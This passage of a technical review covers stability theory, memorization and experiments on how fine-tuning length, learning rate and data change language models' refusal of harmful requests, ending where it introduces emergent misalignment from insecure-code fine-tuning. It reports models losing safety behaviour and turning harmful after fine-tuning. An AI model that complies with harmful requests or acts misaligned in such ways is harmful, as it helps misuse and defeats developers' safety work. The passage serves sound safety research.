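|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 divided by the epoch number | 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.100 | 0.37 |
| Halves every epoch | 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| Quarters every epoch | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

If the loss quarters every epoch, the bound never exceeds 0.04, and almost all of it accumulates by the third epoch. If the loss is inversely proportional to the epoch number, the bound keeps growing, but only as the square root of training length.

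The bound also keeps growing when the loss levels off above zero. If the loss settles at 0.02, each further epoch adds 0.004 to the bound, so a hundred epochs add 0.4. Lei and colleagues point out that smoothness alone does not, in general, justify counting only the part of the loss above that level, since doing so would imply faster learning than known lower bounds allow. This matters for text because several answers to a request may be equally good, and the loss on any one of them stays well above zero until the model has learned that particular wording.

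The average can also hide the examples that matter most. Suppose the model has fitted 990 of the 1,000 exchanges almost perfectly, but the ten that contradict the others still have a loss of 0.5 each. The average loss is then about 0.005, and the bound grows by only 0.002 per epoch. But each of the ten can move the parameters by up to 0.01 every time the model trains on it.

The dependence can remain even when the bound is flat. With a convex loss, training on the shared examples does not necessarily shrink the gap between the runs, so a gap of 0.04 can persist indefinitely. The loss on an unusual exchange may have fallen because the model trained on it several times. In that case, longer training stops adding to the dependence only because the model has already learned the example.

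### When the bound grows only logarithmically

For some loss functions, the gradient shrinks faster than the square root of the loss. The gradient of the logistic loss, which is standard for two-way classification, is no larger than the loss itself if the inputs have length at most 1. The bound after 100 epochs in the second row of the table would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.37.

Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, use this property to study linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier labels without error. The margin $\lambda$ says how clearly it can do so. They leave an example out instead of replacing it, and bound the resulting change in the averaged parameters by

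$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_S(w_t)$$

for the logistic loss. On separable data the losses fall quickly enough that their sum is at most about $(\ln T)^2/(2\alpha\lambda^2)$. Multiplying the two gives roughly

$$\frac{(\ln T)^2}{2\lambda^2 n}$$

The learning rate has little net effect on how much the model depends on individual examples. A higher rate makes each update larger, but the model also fits the data sooner, so fewer large updates follow. This holds only for learning rates below a limit set by the smoothness of the loss.

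With $n=1{,}000$ and a margin of 0.5, the bound is about 0.10 after 1,000 steps and 0.38 after a million. The worst-case convex bound at a learning rate of 0.01 rises from 0.02 to 20 over the same steps. So if the data are separable and the loss is logistic, training for a thousand epochs need not make the model depend much more on individual examples than training for ten.

The result depends on the shape of the loss. For losses that fall only as a power of the margin, $y^{-a}$, the part of Schliserman and Koren's bound that reflects instability grows with the number of steps $T$ as $T^{2/(2+a)}$. For $a=1$, ten times as many steps multiply it by 4.6, and their guarantee for new data is best after about one epoch's worth of steps.

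Language models train on softmax cross-entropy, which has the favourable exponential tail, and the theorem for gradient descent covers this loss with many classes. But the theorem covers only linear classifiers, and training a language model also changes the features beneath the final layer. Separability is also a strong assumption. A small fine-tuning dataset may never pair the same request with different answers, so a large model can fit all of it, but possibly only with a tiny margin. The bound scales with $1/\lambda^2$, so reducing the margin $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the bound a hundred times larger.

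Lei and colleagues (2026) show that with momentum, as with plain SGD, the mean squared distance between the runs is at most a multiple of the summed training losses. Their theorem requires a learning rate of at most about $0.0025/\beta$ when the momentum fraction is 0.9. One factor in the bound keeps growing with the number of epochs even after every loss has reached zero. This growth must be a by-product of the proof, because a run soon stops moving once its gradients are zero.

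The same paper shows how much the growth rate depends on averaging. It cites a construction by Amit Attia and Tomer Koren in which the uniform stability of Nesterov's accelerated method, a form of momentum, worsens exponentially with the number of steps, even though the loss is convex and smooth. For the stochastic version of that method, Lei and colleagues prove that the average distance grows at most polynomially. The two results are compatible because they concern different algorithms and the construction needs only one bad dataset.

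### What a pretrained starting point changes

If small losses make for small pushes, a model that starts with small losses should depend less on individual examples. Kuzborskij and Lampert make this precise for on-average stability. For convex losses and learning rates of $c/\sqrt t$, they obtain

$$\epsilon = O\left(\sqrt{c\,(R(w_1)-R^*)}\;\frac{T^{1/4}}{n} + c\,\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt T}{n}\right)$$

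Here $R(w_1)$ is the expected loss on new data at the starting point, $R^*$ is the lowest achievable value, and $\sigma$ measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another. A good starting point shrinks the part of the bound that contains $R(w_1)$, but it doesn't reduce $\sigma$, which multiplies the faster-growing part. If the gradients differ greatly between examples, the bound is no better than the worst-case one.

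For neural networks, the curvature at the starting point also matters. In the worst-case theorem for learning rates of $c/t$, the bound grows as $T^{q/(q+1)}$, where $q$ is $c$ times the greatest curvature anywhere. Kuzborskij and Lampert replace the greatest curvature with the average curvature at the start, plus a correction for the initial loss and the gradient noise. They tested the formula on a small convolutional network with 18,000 parameters that learned to recognize handwritten digits. The greatest curvature they found was about 1,692, and they set $c=0.001$, so the worst-case $q$ is about 1.7. Ten times as many steps would then multiply the bound by 4.3. If the average curvature at the start were a tenth as large, the factor would be 1.4.

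In that experiment, the data-dependent bound was roughly ten times tighter than the worst-case bound. It was even tighter when computed from partly trained networks, taken every 200 steps, probably because the validation loss had already fallen.

These figures are better read as an illustration than as a guarantee. The theorem requires $c$ to be at most $1/\beta$, which is about 0.0006 for a curvature of 1,692, so the experiment did not meet this condition. Another, far stricter condition requires $c$ to be below about 0.0013 for a run of 1,000 steps, even with $\beta=1$. The learning rates for the whole run then add up to 0.0098, less than a single step at a constant 0.01. Both theorems also cover only the first pass over the data.

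The general lesson still applies to fine-tuning, but it depends on the starting loss on the fine-tuning data, however capable the model is otherwise. Suppose a model complies with harmful requests 1% of the time, and a developer fine-tunes it on exchanges in which it complies. The initial loss on such an exchange is about 4.6. For an exchange whose answer the model would already have given with 90% probability, the loss is about 0.1. The limit on the gradient is 6.6 times as high for the first exchange as for the second. Starting from a pretrained model therefore offers the least protection against examples that contradict the model's existing behaviour, which are often the examples of interest in safety work.

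*A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (2023) approximates the loss around a chosen point with a Taylor expansion, then bounds how far the model moves when one example is left out. It justifies the approximation with the empirical finding that fine-tuned weights stay very close to the pretrained ones. Training for many epochs or at a high learning rate makes that less likely to hold, so the approximation is least reliable for the runs in question here.

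### Can the bound level off for non-convex losses?

In Lei and Ying's recursion for non-convex losses, the contribution from the swapped example shrinks with the training loss, but the growth factor of $1+\alpha\beta$ per step remains. A gap that opens in the first epoch may therefore keep growing after the model has fitted all the training examples.

Lei and Ying also prove a bound for the case where the average training loss is convex but the losses on individual examples are not, and it grows much more slowly with training. With $L=\beta=1$, a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 examples, this bound is about 0.065 after one epoch and 1.2 after ten, compared with 42 and $3\times10^{40}$ when the average loss is not convex either. A deep network's average loss is not convex, but the comparison shows that downward curvature in the loss on single examples adds little to the dependence if the other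 examples offset it.

Some bounds stop growing with training length altogether. Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove several for a constant learning rate. For non-convex losses they assume dissipativity:

$$\langle \nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v),\;u-v\rangle \;\ge\; a\,\|u-v\|^2 - K$$

This guarantees that the gradients pull two runs together when they are more than $\sqrt{K/a}$ apart. At shorter distances, the loss may have any number of local maxima and minima. The constant $K$ measures how far the loss is from strongly convex, and a strongly convex loss has $K=0$.

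Their stronger result requires adding a small amount of random noise to the parameters at every step, in addition to the randomness of SGD. The noise must be able to move the parameters anywhere, so that two runs always have some chance of reaching the same parameters, whatever their current values. Over many steps, the influence of earlier steps fades, including early ones that used the swapped example. The distance between the two distributions of possible models therefore stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of training and shrinks as $1/n$.

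The limit can be extremely high, though. Zhu and colleagues give an explicit lower bound on how quickly the runs forget under Gaussian nudges, and it contains a factor that is exponentially small in $1/\alpha^2$. If the other quantities in the exponent are around 1, a learning rate of 0.01 makes this factor about $e^{-10{,}000}$.

Ordinary fine-tuning adds no such nudges. Without them, Zhu and colleagues still obtain a bound that does not grow with the number of steps:

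$$\text{distance}^2 \;\le\; \left(1-(1-\alpha a)^T\right)\left(\frac{C}{n}+\frac{2K}{a}\right)$$

where $C$ collects constants that do not grow with $T$ or $n$. The last term does not contain $n$. With $a=1$ and $K=0.02$, the bound on the distance never falls below 0.2 once training has run for long enough, even with unlimited data. At a learning rate of 0.01, that takes only a few hundred steps. Two runs may, for instance, settle in neighbouring valleys, and dissipativity gives no reason for either to leave. This does not prove that one example among a million really has such an effect. It means that the assumptions are too weak to exclude it.

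Dissipativity is also doubtful for language models. It requires the loss to rise steeply far from the origin, as it does with enough weight decay. Without weight decay, a network that has fitted its data can often lower the loss further by making its weights larger. The parameters of Schliserman and Koren's classifiers grow without limit in this way, and those classifiers are stable for a different reason.

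### How far the theory reaches for language models

A bound that levels off because the gradients shrink relies on small gradients producing small steps. This holds for SGD, but Adam rescales its updates. If all gradients become ten times smaller, Adam's steps stay about the same size until a tiny constant in the denominator starts to matter. An example's effect on a step then depends on its gradient relative to the others. If the model fits all examples at the same pace, an example can move the parameters as far in the tenth epoch as in the first, and the accumulated bound looks more like the top row of the table than the bottom one. The usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards zero partly offsets this by making later steps smaller.

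The learning rate $\alpha$ may also exceed the range that the theorems cover. For convex losses, shared steps are harmless only if $\alpha$ is at most $2/\beta$. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) measured batch sharpness, the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, in image classifiers trained with SGD. Across a range of batch sizes, learning rates and architectures, batch sharpness rose during training until it reached about $2/\alpha$, then hovered there. It would settle near 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and near 400 at 0.005.

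The curvature constant $\beta$ is at least as large as the batch sharpness, so such a run is at or beyond the classical limit. Lowering the learning rate may not bring the run back within the limit, because the curvature can rise enough to offset the change. In the non-convex bounds, the growth factor $1+\alpha\beta$ would then be about 3 or more per step at both the original and the lower rate. The flat region around a good starting point may also not last.

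Andreyev and Beneventano also saw occasional catapults, in which an unlucky series of batches makes the steps overshoot and the loss jumps before falling again. During a jump, examples that the model had already fitted produce large gradients again. They tested models on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but did not test language models. A short fine-tuning run at a very low learning rate might end before it reaches this regime.

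Even a valid bound would not directly describe safety behaviour. Safety tests use prompts other than the swapped example. On-average stability does not cover those prompts, and uniform stability covers them only through a worst-case bound. On-average model stability is more useful here because it limits how far the parameters move. If the probability of refusing a given prompt changes by at most $M$ per unit of parameter distance, a parameter gap of 0.04 can change that probability by at most $0.04M$. But nobody knows a useful value of $M$ for a large language model.

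Changes in loss also still don't match changes in yes-or-no judgements. If a model always gives its more probable response, a fall in the probability of refusal from 51% to 49% changes the answer but raises the loss on the refusal by only 0.04. A fall from 95% to 80% raises that loss by 0.17 without changing the answer. Sampling many responses to each prompt avoids this sudden switch, since the refusal rate then follows the probability of refusal.

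The average effect of training examples can be small even when one of them has a large effect. If one exchange in 1,000 changes some measure by 10 and each of the others changes it by 0.01, the average effect is about 0.02.

The constants are another obstacle. Lei and Ying note that the Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be prohibitively large. In Kuzborskij and Lampert's digit classifier, which has only 18,000 parameters, the steepest slope they found was about 79. Even if the loss were convex, that slope would give a worst-case bound of about 12 after one epoch at a learning rate of 0.001. The true constant could be larger, because the loss may be steeper at parameter values the training run never reached.

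More recent theory has not removed the problem. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) reviews bounds that consider only the region of parameter space a training run visits. Many of these include a term for how much information the run contains about its dataset, which the survey calls essentially intractable for SGD or Adam on deep networks. The newest bounds replace this term with a stability constant. They can help predict performance on new data, but using them to determine how stable the training is would be circular, because the theorems assume the constant rather than derive it.

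Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker try to compute stability for a specific dataset. They report that analytical bounds are vacuous even for small networks, and that plugging estimated constants into the formulas can produce values that are too low. On their toy problem, the estimated version of Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound was consistently below the true gap between training and test loss. Their certified bounds avoid this error and are orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds.

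They also applied the method to three language models with roughly one to two billion parameters, including Llama-3.2-1B, to label tweets as hateful or not. Clipping gradients more strictly gave tighter bounds. But they trained only a small classifier on top of each model's internal representations and left the model itself unchanged. The certificates therefore limit how one training example can affect the labels, and do not extend to fine-tuning that changes what a model writes.

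## Do repeated passes make a fine-tuned model memorize individual examples?

Researchers have to measure how much a large language model depends on a single fine-tuning example, because theory provides no usable figure. They have mostly measured memorization, which is an example's effect on how the model handles that same example. Repeated passes increase memorization, often within the first few epochs. It is much less clear whether the model's behavior on other prompts also comes to depend on the memorized examples.

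### Memorization and on-average stability

On-average stability and the memorization score measure nearly the same thing, although the first tracks loss and the second counts correct answers.

Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, averages the memorization score over all examples and over random datasets, which gives

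$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_S\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(A,S')\right] - \mathbb{E}_S\left[\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(A,S)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the error rate on new data after training on $n-1$ examples, and the second is the error rate on the training data after training on all $n$. (The terms appear in the opposite order in Feldman's lemma. This must be a mistake, because that order would usually make the average score negative.) On-average stability equals the same gap when both error rates are measured after training on $n$ examples. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states this equality for any loss. The two gaps typically differ by less than $1/n$.

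A classifier that gets 99% of its training examples right and 75% of new ones therefore has an average memorization score of about 0.24. A developer can estimate a language model's on-average stability from its training and held-out loss curves. Suppose that after three epochs the loss per answer is 0.5 on the fine-tuning data and 1.5 on held-out data from the same source. The model then typically gives a training answer about 2.7 times the probability it would have given if that exchange had been left out of the data. If further epochs widen the gap, training on an example is having a larger effect, on average, on the model's loss on that same example. The curves do not show which examples account for the increase.

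### Why accuracy can require memorization

Feldman proposed an explanation for why successful models memorize so much. He treats a dataset as a mixture of many kinds of example, a few common and most rare. A dataset of $n$ examples will contain some kinds only once. If such a kind makes up about $1/n$ of all data, it will come up again, and memorizing its one example improves accuracy on the whole kind. If it is far rarer, memorizing its example gains almost nothing. A training procedure can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so the most accurate procedure has to memorize the example in both.

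The cost of not doing so is at least $\tau_1$ for every once-seen example that the model gets wrong, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind. In words, $\tau_1$ is the frequency one should expect of a kind that has turned up exactly once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, a model that fits none of these examples makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible model, which itself errs about 15% of the time.

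The argument holds only if rare kinds of example together make up a substantial share of the data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) suggests 5–10%. Labels must also usually be right. If they are, even a mislabelled example is worth memorizing when it is the only one of its kind, because the procedure has no better evidence about that kind.

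Feldman and Zhang tested the idea on image classifiers by training thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each image was in the training set of about 70% of the models and missing from the rest, so they could use the same models to score every image. Measuring every memorization score directly would have taken millions of runs. For the ImageNet photographs they used 2,000 models, which by their error formula gives a typical error of at most about 0.05 per score. The scores describe training on 70% of the data, so they match the original definition closely but not exactly.

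About 32% of the ImageNet training images had scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. Accuracy on 1,462 test images depended noticeably on at least one memorized training image of the same class, and for 1,298 of them, only one training image had such an effect.

### What this implies for rare safety cases

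Suppose that only one of a developer's 1,000 exchanges concerns a forged reference for a childminder, and that the model declines to write it. If the other refusals already lead the model to decline such requests, this exchange has a memorization score near zero. Otherwise, the model's behaviour on all requests of this kind may depend on that one exchange. If an annotator had mistakenly written a helpful answer, the model's behaviour could depend on that mistake in the same way, because a procedure that learns from good one-off cases will tend to learn from bad ones too.

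Limiting memorization therefore reduces accuracy more on rare cases. For a ten-class problem with 5,000 kinds of example, Feldman calculates that capping every memorization score at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error with 50,000 examples and about 3.5 with 10,000. Feldman and Zhang expect techniques that shorten training to affect memorization as well. An exchange that appears only once in the data directly updates the model once per epoch, so a short run could leave the model mishandling such requests even if its average refusal rate looks fine.

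Feldman's argument assumes that a learning procedure often cannot predict a label without having seen it. This assumption is weaker in fine-tuning, because a pretrained model can usually predict how a cautious assistant would respond to an unfamiliar request. The argument therefore applies best where the developer wants a response the model would not have predicted. It also implies that a single example mainly affects the model's behavior on similar examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) qualifies this slightly, suggesting that memorized rare examples also help with new combinations of their features.

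### Recitation during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning studies rarely estimate memorization scores, which would require retraining the model many times. Instead, they test whether the model can recite a training text. The researcher gives the model the opening of the text, has it always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and checks whether the continuation matches the original exactly.

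Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Pythia, Llama and Mistral models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. After every epoch, they tested whether the model could reproduce the next 20 tokens of each example, and they averaged the results over ten runs. Verbatim reproduction rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the validation loss or task score was at its best. The common rule of stopping at the lowest validation loss therefore does not prevent memorization. It left substantially more than stopping at the best task score did, especially when the training data included instructions.

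The researchers also counted how many runs of four, five or six tokens from the original example appeared in the model's continuation. Most examples that the model would go on to recite in full already had much higher overlap than the others one epoch earlier. The researchers therefore proposed stopping training once the average overlap across the fine-tuning data exceeds 20%. They also tried adding a penalty to the loss for short phrases to which the model assigns much higher probability than the pretrained model did.

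| Model | Recited, no countermeasure | Recited, stopping rule | Recited, phrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Pythia 12B | 21.8% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.4% |

The stopping rule more than halves recitation but also lowers task performance. Across the six models in the full comparison, it left performance 7.8 points below the best achieved, while the penalty left it 5.0 points below. Slack and Al Moubayed report about 40% less recitation with the penalty than with the stopping rule, but their averages (5.4% with the penalty and 8.3% with the stopping rule) give about 35%.

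To separate reciting a text from learning its content, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, generated documents about invented events, which could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They trained Llama and Gemma models on batches of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. The share of training documents whose last 50 tokens the models reproduced exactly was near zero before training and rose with the number of epochs. For held-out documents, it stayed near zero.

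The loss on held-out documents fell at first and later rose. In the early phase, which ended well before five epochs, the models learned things that carried over to other texts. When fiction made up half or all of each batch, the researchers saw recitation without this early phase. How often the examples recur thus seems to matter as well as the total amount of training.

### Which texts a model recites, and which it forgets

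A model can memorize some texts after a single pass. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models for one epoch on a million sequences and tested whether they could recite 50 tokens. They excluded sequences that the base model could already recite, since recitation alone does not prove that fine-tuning caused it. For Pythia 1.4B, the rate ranged from 0.015% on general web text to 4.6% on emails from the energy company Enron. These rates are not directly comparable with Slack and Al Moubayed's because this test was stricter and the datasets were much larger.

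The researchers could largely predict from the base model alone which sequences a model would recite after fine-tuning. The most useful predictors were a low loss on the sequence and a large drop in that loss after one trial training step on it. In most settings, a classifier using such features ranked a recited sequence above an unrecited one at least 90% of the time. Its accuracy barely changed across three fine-tuning seeds, so recitation seems to depend much more on the text and the starting model than on the random seed.

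They then compared recited sequences with unrecited ones that were about as hard for the base model and were learned about as fast. The recited ones usually shared far more text with the rest of the fine-tuning data. Among the fast-learned sequences in a set of mathematical web pages, eight-token phrases from a recited sequence occurred a median of about 4,700 times elsewhere in the data, compared with 35 for an unrecited one. A model may therefore recite a text because many other examples contain the same phrases. In that case, removing the text would change little, so its memorization score could be close to zero.

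A model can also forget a text after learning it, because every later update may overwrite it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split each change in a sequence's loss into contributions from the different parts of an update. Each contribution has the form

$$-\,\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi,u)$$

where $u$ is one part of the update, such as the part due to a single training text, and $\Phi$ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged along the step. A positive cosine means that this part of the update helps the model learn the sequence, and a negative one means that it helps the model forget.

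They applied this to saved checkpoints from the pre-training of Pythia models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, memorized texts responded more strongly to their own updates than unmemorized texts did to theirs. The cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized texts that occurred more than five times in the data, about 0.25 for those that occurred at most five times, and about 0.18 for unmemorized texts. The rest of the training data worked against the frequent memorized texts, as shown by a negative and falling cosine, but had almost no average effect on the rare ones. Apparently, the model needed repetition to memorize the frequent texts because other updates kept erasing them, but it could retain rare texts that the other data didn't disturb.

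If fine-tuning works similarly, extra epochs matter most for exchanges that conflict with the rest of the data, because each pass restores the effect that other exchanges have partly undone. An exchange on a subject no other exchange covers might keep its effect after one pass, as in the worst case for convex losses. This extrapolates from pre-training, and Eichin and colleagues studied only 32 sequences of each type, using simulated updates without momentum.

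Their work also shows that the recitation test can be fragile, since one changed token is enough to fail it. They could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had recorded as memorized by the same models, probably because of small numerical differences between computer systems.

### Learning rate and number of steps under a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much a training procedure can depend on one example. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by the addition or removal of one example, and any set $O$ of possible trained models, it requires

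$$\Pr[A(D)\in O] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O] + \delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget, unrelated to the $\epsilon$ of uniform stability, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. To meet the requirement, developers clip each example's gradient and add random noise to every update.

*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) shows that if $\delta$ is zero, no memorization score can exceed $1-e^{-\epsilon}$. Differential privacy also directly limits how much an example can change the model's behaviour on any other prompt, including its safety behaviour. Suppose a model trained with a particular exchange in its data refuses 60% of the time, averaged over seeds. With a budget $\epsilon$ of 0.1, removing the exchange would leave that average between about 56% and 64%. With a budget of 8, almost any rate would be possible, and the cap on the memorization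 score would be 0.9997. Budgets from 1 to 16 are common in fine-tuning. The budget for a group of $k$ examples is $k$ times as large.

At these budgets, models with the same guarantee can memorize very different amounts, depending on the training settings. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on the Enron emails and Llama 2 models on invented author profiles. They varied the learning rate, number of steps and batch size, and adjusted the noise so that every model in a comparison had the same guarantee. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in loss. Even so, at a budget of 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B could name the genre of more than 80% of the invented authors, while others had learned very little about them. The training data in this test included four versions of each profile, counting paraphrases, so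 a guarantee for a single text protected the underlying fact less well. The random seed mattered much less than the settings.

The researchers fitted a linear model that predicts memorization from the logarithm of each setting. They measured memorization of the emails by how short a prompt could draw out a private detail, and of the profiles by how often the model named the right genre. Because these measures differ, the coefficients are comparable only within a column.

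| Setting | GPT-2 small, emails (budget 4) | Llama 2 7B, profiles (budget 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |

Raising any of the three increased memorization. In both experiments, doubling the learning rate had about 1.4 times the effect of doubling the number of steps. Halving the learning rate while doubling the number of steps leaves the convex stability bound unchanged, but the fitted model predicts that it reduces memorization. Hu and colleagues recommend the lower learning rate when choosing between settings with the same product of learning rate and total examples processed.

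The coefficient for steps is harder to interpret than the one for the learning rate. A longer run needs more noise per step to keep the same guarantee, so the coefficient combines the effects of extra training and extra noise. The noise does not depend on the learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning adds no noise, and the researchers regard the regression as exploratory, so the directions of the effects are more trustworthy than their sizes.

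### Recitation says little about conduct

A model's ability to recite an exchange doesn't show that its values depend even partly on that exchange. Suppose all 200 refusals in the developer's dataset end with the same apology. After a few epochs, the model may recite the apology from every one of them, but removing any single refusal would change neither the recitation nor the refusal rate.

Borkar and colleagues found that a model's other abilities depended little on the texts it recited. They removed the 10% of sequences that their classifier ranked as most likely to be memorized, then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B again. The recitation rate on computer code fell from 3.72% to 1.87%, compared with 3.65% after removing a random 10%. On the mathematical pages, it fell from 0.86% to 0.01%. Perplexity on held-out text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy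 on each of five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points. They did not measure refusals or other safety behaviour, so removal may have had a small effect there.

Memorized examples can make a large difference to how a model handles very similar inputs. In CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, Feldman and Zhang removed the memorized training images that strongly affected particular test images. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 2.5 points, nearly all of it from the affected images. If safety behaviour works the same way, a memorized exchange would mostly change the model's answers to very similar requests, which a general set of test prompts may not contain.

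Training can also change a model's behaviour without making it able to recite the training documents. The models that Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained got better at multiple-choice questions about the invented events before the strongest model could recite all the documents. They improved least after training on bare lists of the facts, even though their loss on those lists was close to zero. There were few lists, so the models also saw each one more often, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format. Accuracy rose only slightly less on questions about events that the researchers had kept out of training than on questions about the other events. The models had evidently learned something that the documents had in common, which need not have depended on any single document.

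A fine-tuned model could pick up a habit of compliance in the same way, from many exchanges, without being able to repeat any of them. An early-stopping rule based on recitation would not detect this, because it checks only whether the model's output matches the training text.

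## How do training length and learning rate change safety behaviour?

A model's answers to harmful requests show habits of compliance that recitation tests miss. Several research groups have therefore tested safety behaviour after each epoch or at several learning rates. When the training data is the same in every run, these experiments show how much behaviour changes but not which examples caused the change.

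### Ordinary data

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two widely used collections of general questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They used versions without safety-related questions and cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly, 14,624 pairs. They trained with LoRA for five epochs at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, using batches of 64, or about 229 steps per epoch. They repeated every run with five seeds.

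After each epoch, the researchers gave the model the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a test that covers 44 kinds of risk. The harmfulness score is the share of requests for which a second language model judged that the answer gave substantial help. In all four combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning raised the score well above the original model's. After the first epoch, the score either kept rising or stayed at the higher level.

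The score also depended on the seed. The difference was largest for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a gap of about 40 requests. Some of this gap comes from sampling, because the model ran at a temperature of 0.7 and could answer the same request differently each time. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model five times at this temperature, its score also varied, generally by more than the original model's did.

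This spread helps explain an earlier disagreement. Qi and colleagues (2024) reported that harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs, while Lyu and colleagues (2024) reported that it generally rose with more epochs. Fraser and colleagues point out that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost, so a small fall between two measurements could easily be chance. The data may also have mattered, since Qi and colleagues used general instructions and Lyu and colleagues used school mathematics. The newer results favour a rise or a plateau, but they cover only two small models at one learning rate.

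Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to the versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, part of the rise may have happened because the models learned to answer requests at all, rather than because they lost a tendency to refuse.

A higher score also doesn't always mean worse answers. When a model didn't refuse a hate-speech request, Fraser and colleagues measured how toxic its answer was. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average. Llama's changed less, even though Llama fulfilled more requests as training went on.

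They then replaced the answers in both datasets with answers Llama itself had generated, and trained Llama on those, to separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of the fine-tuning process. The harmfulness scores were much lower than with the original answers. When trained on Dolly's questions, the model became safer after one epoch and ended up only slightly less safe than it had started. The number of examples and epochs was the same as before, so the number of steps alone can't explain the damage.

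There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a model samples answers from its own probabilities, the gradients on those answers average to zero at the start of training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\left[\nabla_w \log p_w(y)\right] = 0$$

Here $p_w(y)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $w$ assigns to answer $y$. When the model is trained on its own answers, each answer changes the parameters, but the changes tend to cancel out. Training on answers from another source consistently moves the model towards a different way of responding.

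All five seeds used the same pairs, so the experiment does not show whether the rise depended on particular pairs. A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini is even harder to interpret. After fine-tuning, its harmfulness score was lower than the original model's, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied extra safety measures during or after training.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, compared one epoch of fine-tuning with three for six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 harmless English exchanges, translations of these into eight other languages, and three seeds. One epoch of English fine-tuning could greatly change how often a model complied with SORRY-Bench requests. It raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance from 30.2% to 65.5% and lowered Qwen3-0.6B's from 83.2% to 69.8%. Training for three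 epochs instead of one seldom changed the scores on English requests much.

In limited tests with five epochs, compliance often fell to zero, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to a collapse of the models' abilities. A model that can no longer write a useful answer cannot help with a harmful request either, so a developer who looked only at compliance could mistake a broken model for a safe one. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately chose settings that change a model quickly, and gentler training might take longer to do such damage. Their comparisons between languages replace all 1,000 exchanges at once, so the effect of any single exchange is unknown.

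### Why narrowly bad data has broad effects

Research on emergent misalignment provides the clearest evidence on harmful data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical or financial advice.

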